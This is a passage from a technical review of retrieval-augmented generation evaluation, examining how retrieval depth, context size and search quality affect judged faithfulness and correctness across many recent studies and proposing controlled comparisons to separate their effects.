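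Refusals may also have contributed. The prompt instructed the model to use only the retrieved documents and to write "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if they fell short. A model that followed this prompt would refuse every question when the context was empty. Bal and Puhan don't report how many answers were refusals, and they describe the no-context answers as coherent but generic, so the model evidently didn't always follow the prompt. They take the answer relevance of 0.287 as evidence that GPT-4o-mini's own biomedical knowledge is unreliable. But if the no-context runs used the same prompt, the model was told not to use that knowledge, and the score may be low partly because it was following that instruction.

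Across the five search strategies, faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 while contextual precision ranged from 0.671 to 0.852. Bal and Puhan credit the strict prompt, which they think kept the model from inventing facts even when the context was poor. That is plausible, but a score that only penalizes contradictions would also stay flat if the model had added unsupported facts that did not conflict with the context. The study did not test a looser prompt, so its results cannot separate these explanations. Every search also used k = 10, so the results do not show how faithfulness changes with context size.

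Bal and Puhan acknowledge that using one model as both writer and judge may have favoured its own style, though the size of that effect is unknown. Changing the judge can change the scores substantially. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the reported rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's. Most of the difference looks like general leniency in the weaker judge, though the larger rise for Haiku's own answers is consistent with some self-preference.

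### Faithfulness masking

Refusals can also hide a failure to use evidence that is in the context. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) call this faithfulness masking in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They built long contexts from 38 novels by Balzac, condensing the text to reach each target length, and inserted a paragraph of invented facts that fitted the story. Four models then answered 30 questions per text. Some questions asked for an inserted fact (extraction), some for a conclusion drawn from the facts (inference), and some about things the text did not mention. Faithfulness here is the share of questions about missing facts on which the model did not invent an answer, so a refusal counts as faithful and no claims are checked against passages.

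The main test used ten context lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's limit, and ten positions for the paragraph. Each model answered every quiz twice, once with a standard prompt and once with an added instruction not to make anything up and to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing. ChatGPT-5-mini graded the answers against a key, and its grades matched a human's on 59 of 60 sampled answers.

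With ChatGPT-5-mini at its limit of 272,000 tokens, the faithfulness score rose from 73% to 90% under the stricter prompt. The extraction score fell from 89% to 72% and the inference score from 88% to 68%, although the facts were in the text. The grader gave 0 to both wrong answers and refusals, so the scores don't show how many of the new failures were refusals. Refusals are still the likely cause, because the two prompts differed only in the added instruction.

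Context length affected extraction and inference but left the faithfulness score almost unchanged. With the stricter prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini averaged 90.3% on extraction across all context lengths but scored 72% at the longest. Its faithfulness was 89.8% on average and 90% at the longest.

The other three models did not show the same trade-off. At their longest contexts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by no more than two points on any measure when the prompt changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about three points in faithfulness and two in inference, but lost two in extraction. A stricter prompt can therefore reduce invention without much loss on the other measures.

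Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through each model's longest context instead of keeping them in one paragraph. When the facts were spread in a bell-shaped pattern, with most near the middle, the stricter prompt lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's scores on both extraction and inference from 60% to 0% and raised its faithfulness score from 80% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single quiz, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A program that replied "Not mentioned in the text or story" to every question would also have scored 0% on extraction and inference and 100% on faithfulness.

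## What other experiments found when retrieval or context size changed

In the HotpotQA comparison, Adaptive-k had the largest context, the lowest precision and the highest judged scores. Experiments on other systems show no consistent pattern. As contexts grew, answers got better in some studies and worse in others, and in one study precision rose while faithfulness fell. Most researchers who varied k measured whether the answers were correct, and few had a judge grade faithfulness.

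### Faithfulness when only k changes

Li and Iwata (2026), in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, ran one of the few direct tests. Their system uses passages from syllabuses to answer students' questions about 97 courses at a Japanese university. They changed only k, keeping the search method, the prompt and the answering model fixed. The model, RakutenAI-7B-instruct, is small enough to run on the university's own hardware. GPT-5.5 wrote 100 test questions, 75 with answers in the syllabuses and 25 without. Li and Iwata scored the system's answers with Ragas's faithfulness measure.

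Each answerable question needed either one passage or three, so precision at k = 10 could not exceed 0.1 or 0.3, respectively. Faithfulness stayed fairly steady at small values of k and fell after k = 10. The model wrote a new answer for each context, so faithfulness could fall even with a perfect judge. Li and Iwata think the unnecessary passages overwhelmed a small model. They do not name the judge model or report a human check, so the judge may also have missed support in the longer contexts.

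Raising k did clearer harm on the 25 unanswerable questions. The model should have refused all of them, but its refusal rate generally fell as k rose, even though none of the added passages contained an answer. Without any passages, the model had refused 70 of the 75 answerable questions. Li and Iwata suggest that passages that superficially resembled the question encouraged the model to answer. They computed faithfulness only on the answerable questions, so these unsupported answers did not affect the score.

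On public health questions, *Healthier LLMs* (2026) also reports a fall. Its judge rated far fewer answers as faithful when the needed passage ranked lower in the context, while completeness and clarity declined only modestly. But its "faithfulness" score appears to penalise guidance the question did not call for, even if the context contains it. A larger context offers more such guidance, so this kind of score could fall as k grows even if the context supported every claim.

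### Correctness when k changes

A correctness score compares the answer with a reference, so it can show whether extra passages added useful evidence. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers. Each writer returned to the same themes for years, so a search finds many passages that resemble the right one but don't support the answer. The benchmark has 2,099 questions, each with quoted gold evidence.

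With an ordinary similarity search, raising k from 5 to 15 had these effects:

| | k = 5 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence precision | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| Evidence recall | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| Answer correctness (out of 100) | 54.8 | 61.4 |

Multiplying precision by k gives about 1.0 supporting passage per question at k = 5 and 1.5 at k = 15. The ten extra passages added only about half a supporting passage on average, but correctness rose by 6.6 points. In the main experiment, GLM-5.1-FP8 wrote the answers and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B graded them. The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts in 91.2% of cases for recall and 88.4% for precision, and its correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with human scores.

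Wu and colleagues found the same relationship across different kinds of systems. HippoRAG2, which follows links between passages, had only 2.1% precision but 88.3% recall, and its answers were the most correct, at 69.1. Mem0, which condenses texts into short memory entries, had the highest precision, 20.2%, and the lowest correctness, 52.8. With ordinary search, 86% of wrong answers came from contexts with less than half the gold evidence.

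Precision mattered more in some settings than in others. On questions that needed one document, HippoRAG2 and LLM-Wiki, a system that organises its material by theme, had the same recall of 95.1%. LLM-Wiki was much more precise (15.9% against 1.2%), but GLM answered more accurately from HippoRAG2's context (78.6 against 73.0). On questions that needed at least three documents, with GPT-4.1-mini answering, the two systems had almost equal recall, and the more precise LLM-Wiki scored higher (68.1 against 56.7). Wu and colleagues suggest that surrounding text can help a model interpret a single passage but makes it harder to combine many.

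The answering model can also determine how much a larger k helps. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested eight models on 17 security scenarios. The table shows the percent recall of four models' answers, not the recall of the search.

| Answering model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 59 | 65 | 69 | 64 |
| Cisco 8B | 43 | 62 | 72 | 71 | 67 |
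| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 68 | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 72 | 86 | 94 | 94 |

Claude's score more than doubled, while GPT-4o gained 23 points by k = 7 and then lost 5. Part of that loss may come from the largest scenario, where 14 chunks exceeded the GPT models' context limits. Claude started low partly because it often answered "Not found" when it had only one chunk, while the GPT models answered from whatever they received. These are older models, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

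Two other studies found smaller effects. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) tested fine-tuned Llama models on 785 questions about Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. The best model's F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.600 at k = 1, 0.617 at k = 2 and 0.632 at k = 4.

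*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raised k from 1 to 20 on questions from the MS MARCO collection. The study's precision measure fell from 95% to 73% as less trustworthy documents entered the context. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference stayed between 0.41 and 0.46, peaking at k = 5 and k = 10. The prompt helped the answering model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, give less weight to untrustworthy documents, which may have limited their effect on the answers.

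*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) found a much sharper reversal. The test used 500 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and did not use a judge model. Each row below averages eight configurations that vary in chunk size and in whether they use reranking.

| k | Source paragraph retrieved | Gold answer in the prompt | F1 | Average input (tokens) |
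|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.426 | 470 |

The prompt contained the gold answer more often with each increase in k, but F1 peaked at k = 3 and was lower at k = 5 than at k = 2. Muthyam suggests that irrelevant text distracted the answering model, flan-t5-base, or that the program cut off part of the prompt.

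The second explanation is more plausible than it may seem. The program limited the context to about 452 tokens and the whole input to 512, but it counted them with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so a context within the first limit could still push the input over the second. Cutting the end of an overlong input would have removed the question and instructions first, because they came after the context. The results for 120-token chunks at k = 5 fit this explanation. Five full chunks total 600 tokens, and although this configuration had the highest share of prompts containing the gold answer, its F1 fell sharply. The peak at k = 3 may therefore be specific to a small model with a very short input limit.

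### Answers that are faithful to misleading passages

Extra passages can also contain errors or slanted accounts. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues built a dataset called RAGuard to test this in *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025). It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with true or false verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions.

The researchers had GPT-4 judge the claim using one document at a time. They labelled a document supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if it judged the document irrelevant to the claim. About 16% of the documents were supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated.

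At k = 1, the search returned a misleading document for 21.3% of the claims. At k = 5, it returned at least one for 44.8% of them, more than double the share. The formula for the chance of finding support also applies to misleading documents. If each of the five documents had an independent 21.3% chance of being misleading, the share would be 1 − 0.787^5, or 70%. The lower observed figure suggests that misleading documents cluster around certain claims or usually rank first.

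Without documents, the eight models in the study judged between 57% and 75% of the claims correctly. All did worse when the system added retrieved documents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Zeng and colleagues chose political claims because they attract misinformation, so the result does not mean that retrieval usually lowers accuracy.

A faithfulness score might not reveal this harm. Suppose a web page wrongly states that Einstein was born in Munich. A system that repeats the error scores 1 for faithfulness because the page supports its claim. The correct answer, Ulm, scores 0 if no retrieved passage mentions it. If a larger context contains both the wrong page and a correct one, both answers score 1, though both would score lower under a metric that penalises contradictions.

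The RAGuard documents usually mislead less directly than the Munich page, through framing or omission rather than outright falsehood. A strict judge could notice that such a document never supports the conclusion the system drew. But a document is labeled misleading when GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a similar model acting as the judge might make the same mistake. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

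### Higher precision with lower faithfulness

In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) report the opposite pattern from the HotpotQA comparison. They studied a system that answers questions about 1,128 documents from the Wyoming Department of Transportation. The baseline searches the whole collection once and writes an answer. The alternative, which they call orchestrated, gives a model several search tools, most of them restricted to one category of documents, such as construction manuals or crash reports. The model can search in up to five rounds before it answers.

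Both systems answered the same 200 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged whether the retrieved text supported every claim in an answer.

| | Baseline | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Recall in the top 10 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Correct answers | 25.5% | 33.5% |

Subedi and colleagues call this a precision–faithfulness paradox, but their precision metric counts a chunk as relevant if it comes from the right category of documents. A tool that can search only the construction manuals will score well on a construction question even if it returns the wrong pages, so the rise from 0.77 to 0.86 does not show that the orchestrated system found better evidence.

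Recall has an unusual definition here: the share of the relevant chunks a system retrieved that rank in its top ten. It therefore falls when a system retrieves more relevant chunks outside the top ten, so the orchestrated system's lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that it missed evidence and its answers lost support. Dividing the number of relevant chunks in the top ten by recall gives a rough total of 8.6 / 0.59, or about 15, for the orchestrated system and 7.7 / 0.93, or about 8, for the baseline. The orchestrated system seems to have retrieved nearly twice as much material from the right categories.

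For 32 questions, Subedi and colleagues also knew which documents contained the answer. In a different configuration of the two systems, the orchestrated one found 26% of those documents and the baseline found 19%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the systems, the orchestrated one found 50% and the baseline 19%, yet the orchestrated system's faithfulness was only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. Missing documents cannot easily explain this score, which is so close to zero that it suggests a more basic failure.

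Missing evidence remains a plausible cause of lower faithfulness on some of the other collections. On Composite-9, which combines nine public sources, the orchestrated system had lower faithfulness (0.59 against 0.77) and answered fewer questions correctly (62% against 78%).

### The search for a cause

Subedi and colleagues tested eight possible explanations for the fall in faithfulness:

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on faithfulness |
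|---|---|---|
| Searching the wrong category | Trained a better program for choosing categories, raising its accuracy from 47% to 76% | 0.369, close to the baseline's 0.347 |
| Poor ranking within a category | Reranked the chunks with a second model | Rose in some tests and fell in others |
| The type of search | Replaced embeddings with a learned keyword search | No consistent winner |
| The index software | Compared two search indexes | Differences of at most 0.094 |
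| Evidence split across rounds | Gave the model all the evidence in one call | 0.591 → 0.600 |
| The format of the answers | Rewrote them in the baseline's format | 0.391 → 0.279 |
| Repeated evidence | Removed near-duplicates | 0.279 → 0.254 |
| The answering model | Used Qwen2.5-7B and the same prompt for both systems | The drop remained, from 0.49 to 0.33 |

They conclude that synthesis across sources is the most likely cause. A model that combines several documents may add a comparison or conclusion that none of them states. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not test it directly. One direct test would be to compare answers that draw on one document with answers that draw on several.

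Some explanations were also ruled out on weak evidence. The reranking and keyword search tests used single-call systems and never changed the orchestrated one. The format test started from a faithfulness of 0.391, which matches the orchestrated system's score in a configuration where the baseline scored 0.347, so that configuration had no drop to explain.

The limit on the evidence given to the judge may also be a cause, and none of the eight tests addresses it. The judge received only the first 15 chunks, each cut to 800 characters. If the orchestrated system gathered more than 15, it could base a claim on text the judge never received, and the judge would correctly find no support in the text it had. Giving each answer a single verdict adds to the problem, because an answer that combines more facts has more chances to fail.

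A human check supports the direction of the result. One annotator rated 78 answers to 39 of the questions, seeing the retrieved evidence but not which system wrote each answer. The average rating was 0.58 for the baseline and 0.41 for the orchestrated system, a gap of 0.17 (p = 0.005). The judge's gap was 0.56. Part of that difference is expected, because the annotator could give partial credit and the judge could not. The judge and the annotator ranked the two systems in the same order, but the correlation between their ratings of individual answers was only 0.13, so they agreed little about which answers were faithful.

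The effect of orchestration on faithfulness also varied with the collection, prompt and index. When every system used the same prompt, orchestration clearly lowered faithfulness on three collections, had a borderline effect on a fourth and had no effect on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. With an earlier prompt and a different index, the orchestrated system was slightly more faithful than the baseline on the Wyoming questions. Two orchestrated systems by other researchers, MA-RAG and SCOUT-RAG, scored only 0.07 and 0.10 in a similar configuration, so the problem is not limited to one design.

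*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) found another case in which better sources lowered faithfulness, with a clearer cause. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote research briefs with citations for 63 tasks, using papers from a search in one condition and the gold papers in the other. A small classifier then checked whether each cited source supported the claim.

| Source of papers | Text shown per paper (characters) | Share of gold papers cited | Faithfulness |
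|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 400 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Search | 1,500 | 0.396 | 0.581 |
| Gold | 400 | 0.625 | 0.367 |
| Gold | 1,500 | 0.604 | 0.580 |

When the model was given only 400 characters of each paper, its answers were less faithful with the right papers than without them. Chaganti explains that with the right papers, the model had to make harder claims without enough text to support them. The gap disappeared at 1,500 characters. Faithfulness scores from a second classifier also rose with more text, but at 1,500 characters the two groups' scores were only approximately equal.

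In the two rows for searched papers, as in the HotpotQA comparison, faithfulness rose although the system chose its sources no better. A good explanation for the rise here is that the model could read more of each paper before making claims about it.

### When precision changes but k does not

Precision can also fall because the collection grows. Subedi and colleagues took the 32 questions with known source documents, fixed k at 10, and added unrelated documents to the index while keeping every source document in it.

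| Documents in the index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| 200 | 0.559 | 0.931 |
| 700 | 0.358 | 0.838 |
| 1,128 | 0.281 | 0.750 |

These figures use the ordinary meaning of recall. Raising k usually lowers precision and improves recall, but here both fell because the collection grew while k stayed at ten. A developer who sees precision fall therefore needs to know whether k or the collection has changed, since only a growing collection pushes evidence out of the context. Subedi and colleagues did not measure faithfulness in this experiment.

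*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) lowered precision without changing the amount of context. Its systems answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Einstein, born in, Ulm". The experiment replaced the surrounding triples in the context with unrelated ones. Across 125 questions, answer F1 changed by only 0.003, well within the margin of error, and faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888. Most correct answers evidently did not depend on the surrounding triples.

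Changing the search strategy can also leave faithfulness almost unchanged, as Bal and Puhan found when they compared five strategies at k = 10. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested 167 combinations of components in their main experiment, using GPT-5.1 both to write the answers and to judge them. The components that improved retrieval were generally different from those that improved faithfulness, and tuning a system for one could hurt the other.

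Levy and colleagues' comparison is coarse because they measured retrieval on 93 questions and answer quality on a different 56. The scores also depended on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded 220 examples, its agreement with GPT-5.1 was modest (kappa = 0.35). They therefore rely more on the systems' ranking than on their exact scores.

### What seems to decide the direction

Four conditions seem to determine whether a larger context raises or lowers judged faithfulness. No study varied all four, so this is an inference from experiments with different questions, models and judges.

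- **Missing evidence at small k.** A larger context helps most when the smaller one lacks something the answer needs. Wu and colleagues' search still missed a third of the evidence at k = 5, which left room for improvement. When a question needs one passage and the search ranks it first, later passages can add little except distraction or false support.
- **The answering model.** A model that can combine passages and ignore irrelevant ones can turn extra evidence into supported claims. A weaker model may add unsupported claims as the context grows, which is how Li and Iwata explain the fall after k = 10.
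- **Misleading passages.** These can lower accuracy while faithfulness stays high. If the model mixes their content with that of other sources and draws its own conclusions, faithfulness can fall as well.
- **Refusals.** Models often refuse less as k grows, so the evaluator's rule for scoring refusals affects whether the average rises or falls.

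## Controlled comparisons that separate evidence quality from context availability

Raising k gives the judge more text, and usually also changes the answer and the amount of gold evidence in the context. Any of these changes could raise the faithfulness score. Four tests help to separate them by holding some of them fixed. All four need extra calls to the judge, and two also need gold passages.

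### Judge each answer against both contexts

In the HotpotQA comparison, Guo and colleagues had the judge grade each system's answers only against that system's own context. A crossed test also grades each answer against the other context:

1. Run the search once per question and save the top three passages and the top ten, so that the large context contains the small one.
2. Have the model write one answer from each context.
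3. Split each answer into claims once and save the list.
4. Have the same judge check both lists of claims against both contexts.

Suppose the average faithfulness scores come out as in this invented table.

| | Judged against the small context | Judged against the large context |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written from the small context | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Answer written from the large context | 0.50 | 0.72 |

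An ordinary comparison would report only 0.55 and 0.72, a rise of 0.17. The other two scores make it possible to split that rise. Changing the judge's context first adds 0.13 (from 0.55 to 0.68), and changing the answer then adds 0.04. In the opposite order, the new answer lowers the score by 0.05 (from 0.55 to 0.50), and the larger context then adds 0.22. Both routes add up to 0.17, and there is no reason to prefer one order, so the usual solution is to average them:

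- judge's context: (0.13 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.175
- new answer: (0.04 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.005

On average, the whole rise comes from giving the judge more text, and the new answers are no better supported than the old ones.

The two estimates of the context's effect differ by 0.09, which is too much to report only their average. This gap can arise even when nothing is wrong with the comparison, because an answer written from ten passages may use facts that appear only in the last seven, so its score drops more when the judge has only the first three. A developer should therefore report all four scores.

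The 0.13 difference is the cleanest measure of context availability because the model wrote those answers without the extra passages, so the passages cannot have improved them. Some of the difference may reflect real support, since the extra passages can contain evidence for claims that the model added from memory. The crossed test separates the effect of the judge's context from that of the answer, but it does not show whether the support the judge found is real.

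Checking the verdicts that changed helps explain a rise in the score. Suppose the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of 200 small-context answers, first with the small context and then with the larger one. If 32 verdicts change from no to yes and six change from yes to no, the score rises by 26/200, or 0.13, and a human has to read only 38 cases. For the 32, the reader checks whether the new passages support the answer. Each of the six probably involves a mistake in one of the two verdicts, because the larger context still contains all the original evidence, unless a new passage contradicts the answer.

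Using the same answers twice also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error on the 0.13 estimate is about ±0.06, compared with about ±0.09 if the two scores came from separate sets of 200 questions.

The test can fail in several ways. A judge may give different verdicts on the same claim and context, so a developer should repeat one of the four cells to measure how often this happens. Dropping refusals can leave different questions in each row, so it is safer to compute the table only on questions the model answered both times and report refusals separately. If the two contexts come from different search methods, the larger one may lack some of the smaller one's evidence, so a change from yes to no may be correct.

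Filling in the missing half of the table for two systems in the HotpotQA comparison would require 400 more verdicts. Basic RAG and Adaptive-k would be a good pair because both take passages from the top of a similarity ranking, and Adaptive-k's context should usually contain Basic RAG's three passages.

### Hold the size fixed and improve the search

If k stays at five while the search improves, a higher score cannot come from a larger number of passages. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) compares improving the search at a fixed k with raising k. The study used 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, averaging about 18,000 tokens each. Given one finding from a paper's abstract, a model had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, and then the statistical result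 that tested it.

All the passages came from the same paper, so many of the wrong ones were on the right topic. The standard search ranked paragraphs by embedding similarity. A second version retrieved 30 paragraphs and had a language model choose the best five. A third did the same after the researchers trained the embedding model to distinguish paragraphs that state a hypothesis or a result from similar ones that do not. In the last condition, the model received only the gold paragraph.

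The table averages the scores of four models: Llama 3.2, gpt-oss, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. F1 combines the share of extracted material that was correct with the share of gold material that the model extracted. In the last column, the model received the correct hypothesis before looking for the result, so mistakes from the first step could not carry over.

| Context | Hypothesis F1 | Result F1 | Result F1 with the correct hypothesis |
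|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search, k = 5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Standard search, k = 10 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Standard search, k = 20 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Full text | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Reranked, k = 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Trained and reranked, k = 5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gold paragraph only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the last column, quadrupling k raised F1 by 0.08, while the best search raised it by 0.18 with k unchanged. Five well-chosen paragraphs gave better results than twenty from the standard search and, on average, better results than the whole paper.

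To see where the gains occurred, Koneru and colleagues then sorted the papers by whether the gold paragraph was in the context before and after each change in the search. Raising k helped mainly when it brought in the gold paragraph. When the paragraph was already there, going from twenty paragraphs to the full text helped little and sometimes did harm. The better searches also helped mainly by finding the gold paragraph more often, although the trained version occasionally dropped one that the previous search had found.

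So both methods worked largely by improving recall. For a given question, precision equals recall × N / k, where N is the number of relevant passages and k is the number retrieved. When both are fixed, precision and recall have to rise together, so a fixed-size test can rule out the number of passages as the cause but cannot show whether the model benefited from the added evidence or from the removal of distracting text. The researchers also report that hypothesis F1 was higher when more of the context's sentences matched the gold hypothesis. That does not separate these explanations either, because a context with no matching sentences also lacks the evidence.

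The gold-paragraph row also changes the context size, from five paragraphs to one, so it doesn't isolate evidence quality either. It is more useful as an upper limit on what a better search could achieve. Even when given only the right paragraph, the models scored just 0.52 on results. Some of the missing details may have been in tables, which the researchers had removed from the papers.

The advantage of a small, well-chosen context also depended on the model. Given the correct hypothesis, Gemini scored 0.39 with the full text and 0.38 with the best five paragraphs, while gpt-oss scored 0.31 and 0.46, respectively.

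An automatic comparison of embeddings decided whether an extracted hypothesis matched the gold one, and GPT-4 broke the statistical results into parts for matching, so none of these scores measures faithfulness. The embedding threshold reached an F1 of only 0.72 on examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. The study shows that better evidence can help more than extra text does, but faithfulness scores might not rise in the same proportions.

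Lahmy and Yozevitch also set k to the same value for every system when they tested SEAL-RAG. All the systems used the same index, search engine and instruction to answer only from the context. One competitor, CRAG, runs a web search when it classifies the retrieved passages as irrelevant. The table shows the results with GPT-4o on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The last column is a rough estimate of how many passages each system actually kept, from the identity above with two gold pages per question (2 × recall / precision).

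| k | System | Precision | Recall | Correct | Implied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic RAG | 85% | 42% | 41% | 1.0 |
| 1 | Self-RAG | 75% | 37% | 59% | 1.0 |
| 1 | CRAG | 54% | 27% | 58% | 1.0 |
| 1 | SEAL-RAG | 91% | 62% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 3 | Basic RAG | 49% | 72% | 68% | 2.9 |
| 3 | Self-RAG | 76% | 55% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 3 | CRAG | 37% | 44% | 69% | 2.4 |
| 3 | SEAL-RAG | 89% | 68% | 77% | 1.5 |

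The contexts were evidently not the same size. With two gold pages per question, recall cannot exceed 50% with one passage, and precision cannot exceed 67% with three different passages. SEAL-RAG's recall was 62% at k = 1 and its precision was 89% at k = 3, so it must have kept more than one passage for some questions at k = 1 and fewer than three for many at k = 3.

This weakens the result at k = 1, where SEAL-RAG may have won partly by having more text. More text cannot explain the result at k = 3, where SEAL-RAG seems to have used about half as many passages as Basic RAG. Its recall was slightly lower, but its accuracy was still 9 percentage points higher. Less distraction might explain this, and so might the facts that SEAL-RAG works out while it searches.

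The systems also differed in ways that setting k to the same value did not control. Self-RAG can rewrite its query and try again up to three times, which may be why it beat Basic RAG by 18 points at k = 1 despite worse evidence. CRAG's web pages may contain the answer without matching a gold title, so its precision and recall probably understate what it found. With its repair step switched off, SEAL-RAG should have worked like Basic RAG, but at k = 1 it answered 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Basic RAG. Something other than the repair step must therefore also have differed.

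On 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA at k = 5, SEAL-RAG with GPT-4o answered 74% correctly and Basic RAG answered 62%. According to the paper's main text, SEAL-RAG's gains are significant at p < 0.001 against every competitor, but the appendix lists several weaker results. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, SEAL-RAG's leads over CRAG at k = 3 and over Adaptive-k with its safety margin were not significant.

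The experiment also measured only correctness. The paper describes a judge that had access to the retrieved passages, but the printed prompt contains only the question, the answer and the reference answer. A system can score well on correctness even when the retrieved passages don't support its answers, as SEAL-RAG's low faithfulness in the 200-question comparison suggests.

A stricter version of the test would fix the number of tokens as well as the number of passages, and report how many of each reached the model. It could also hold recall fixed by including both gold pages in every context and filling the other slots with either unrelated passages or close matches. Any difference in scores between those contexts would come from the distractors alone.

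### Remove or replace the evidence

Correct answers do not always come from the context. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how much of the benefit of the evidence a model obtains by asking each question under four conditions: with no context, with the full context, with retrieved passages, and with only the gold passages. If S is the answer score in each condition, the share of the benefit that a context c provides is

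R = (S_c − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none).

R is 0 if the context is no better than nothing and 1 if it is as good as the gold passages alone. Subtracting S_none removes credit for questions that the model can answer from memory or by guessing.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and scored the answers by word overlap, without a judge model. The retrieved context was the top three chunks from a keyword search. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-14B.

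| Questions | No context | Full context | Retrieved | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 |

On HotpotQA, R is 0.94 for the full context, calculated as (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), and 0.66 for the retrieved passages. Xia calculates R within groups of similar questions and averages the results, which gives 0.91 and 0.64.

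All five models did better with the full context on both sets of Wikipedia questions, and better with the retrieved passages on the synthetic ones. The full context probably helped on the Wikipedia questions because the three retrieved chunks often missed part of the evidence. With 16 chunks from a stronger search, Qwen2.5-14B's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.590 to 0.663, still below the 0.733 it reached with the full context.

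The synthetic result is harder to trust because the inputs may have been truncated. Xia attributes it to the difficulty of using evidence inside a long input, and a separate length test seems to support this. Qwen3-14B obtained 98% of the benefit with contexts of 4,000 tokens, 62% with 8,000, 30% with 16,000 and 15% with 32,000. From 8,000 tokens up, the share roughly halves each time the length doubles. With 32,000 tokens, the model got no benefit from evidence in the first eight tenths of the text, half of it in the ninth tenth and all of it in the last. Both patterns are what we would expect if only about the last 4,800 tokens reached the model. Xia set the limit to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented truncation, but the results fit truncation so closely that I would want a count of the tokens actually processed before accepting Xia's explanation.

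 The HotpotQA result is less exposed to this problem, because ten of its passages usually come to fewer than 2,000 tokens.

R is meaningless when the gold passages score no better than no context, because its denominator is then zero or negative. On the 200 HotpotQA questions, this ruled out 8 to 10 of the 38 groups, depending on the model. For the three models that Xia examined in detail, all the excluded groups were comparison questions, which a model can often answer correctly without any passages. R therefore describes only the questions on which evidence helped, and Xia also reports the ordinary scores for all the questions.

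Retrieved chunks can also score higher than the gold passages, as they did in the synthetic row, where R is about 1.08. Text around the gold evidence can help a model interpret it.

The formula requires a score that does not depend on the context, such as correctness. With an empty context, a faithfulness score would depend on how the tool defines faithfulness for that case, not on what the model knew.

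Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed evidence differently in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 pairs of contexts. The two contexts in a pair share a question, but only one contains enough information to answer it. For 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers swapped one supporting passage for an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model rewrote the passage to remove or blur the key information, leaving most of the text unchanged. Two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and rejected 21% to 24% of them.

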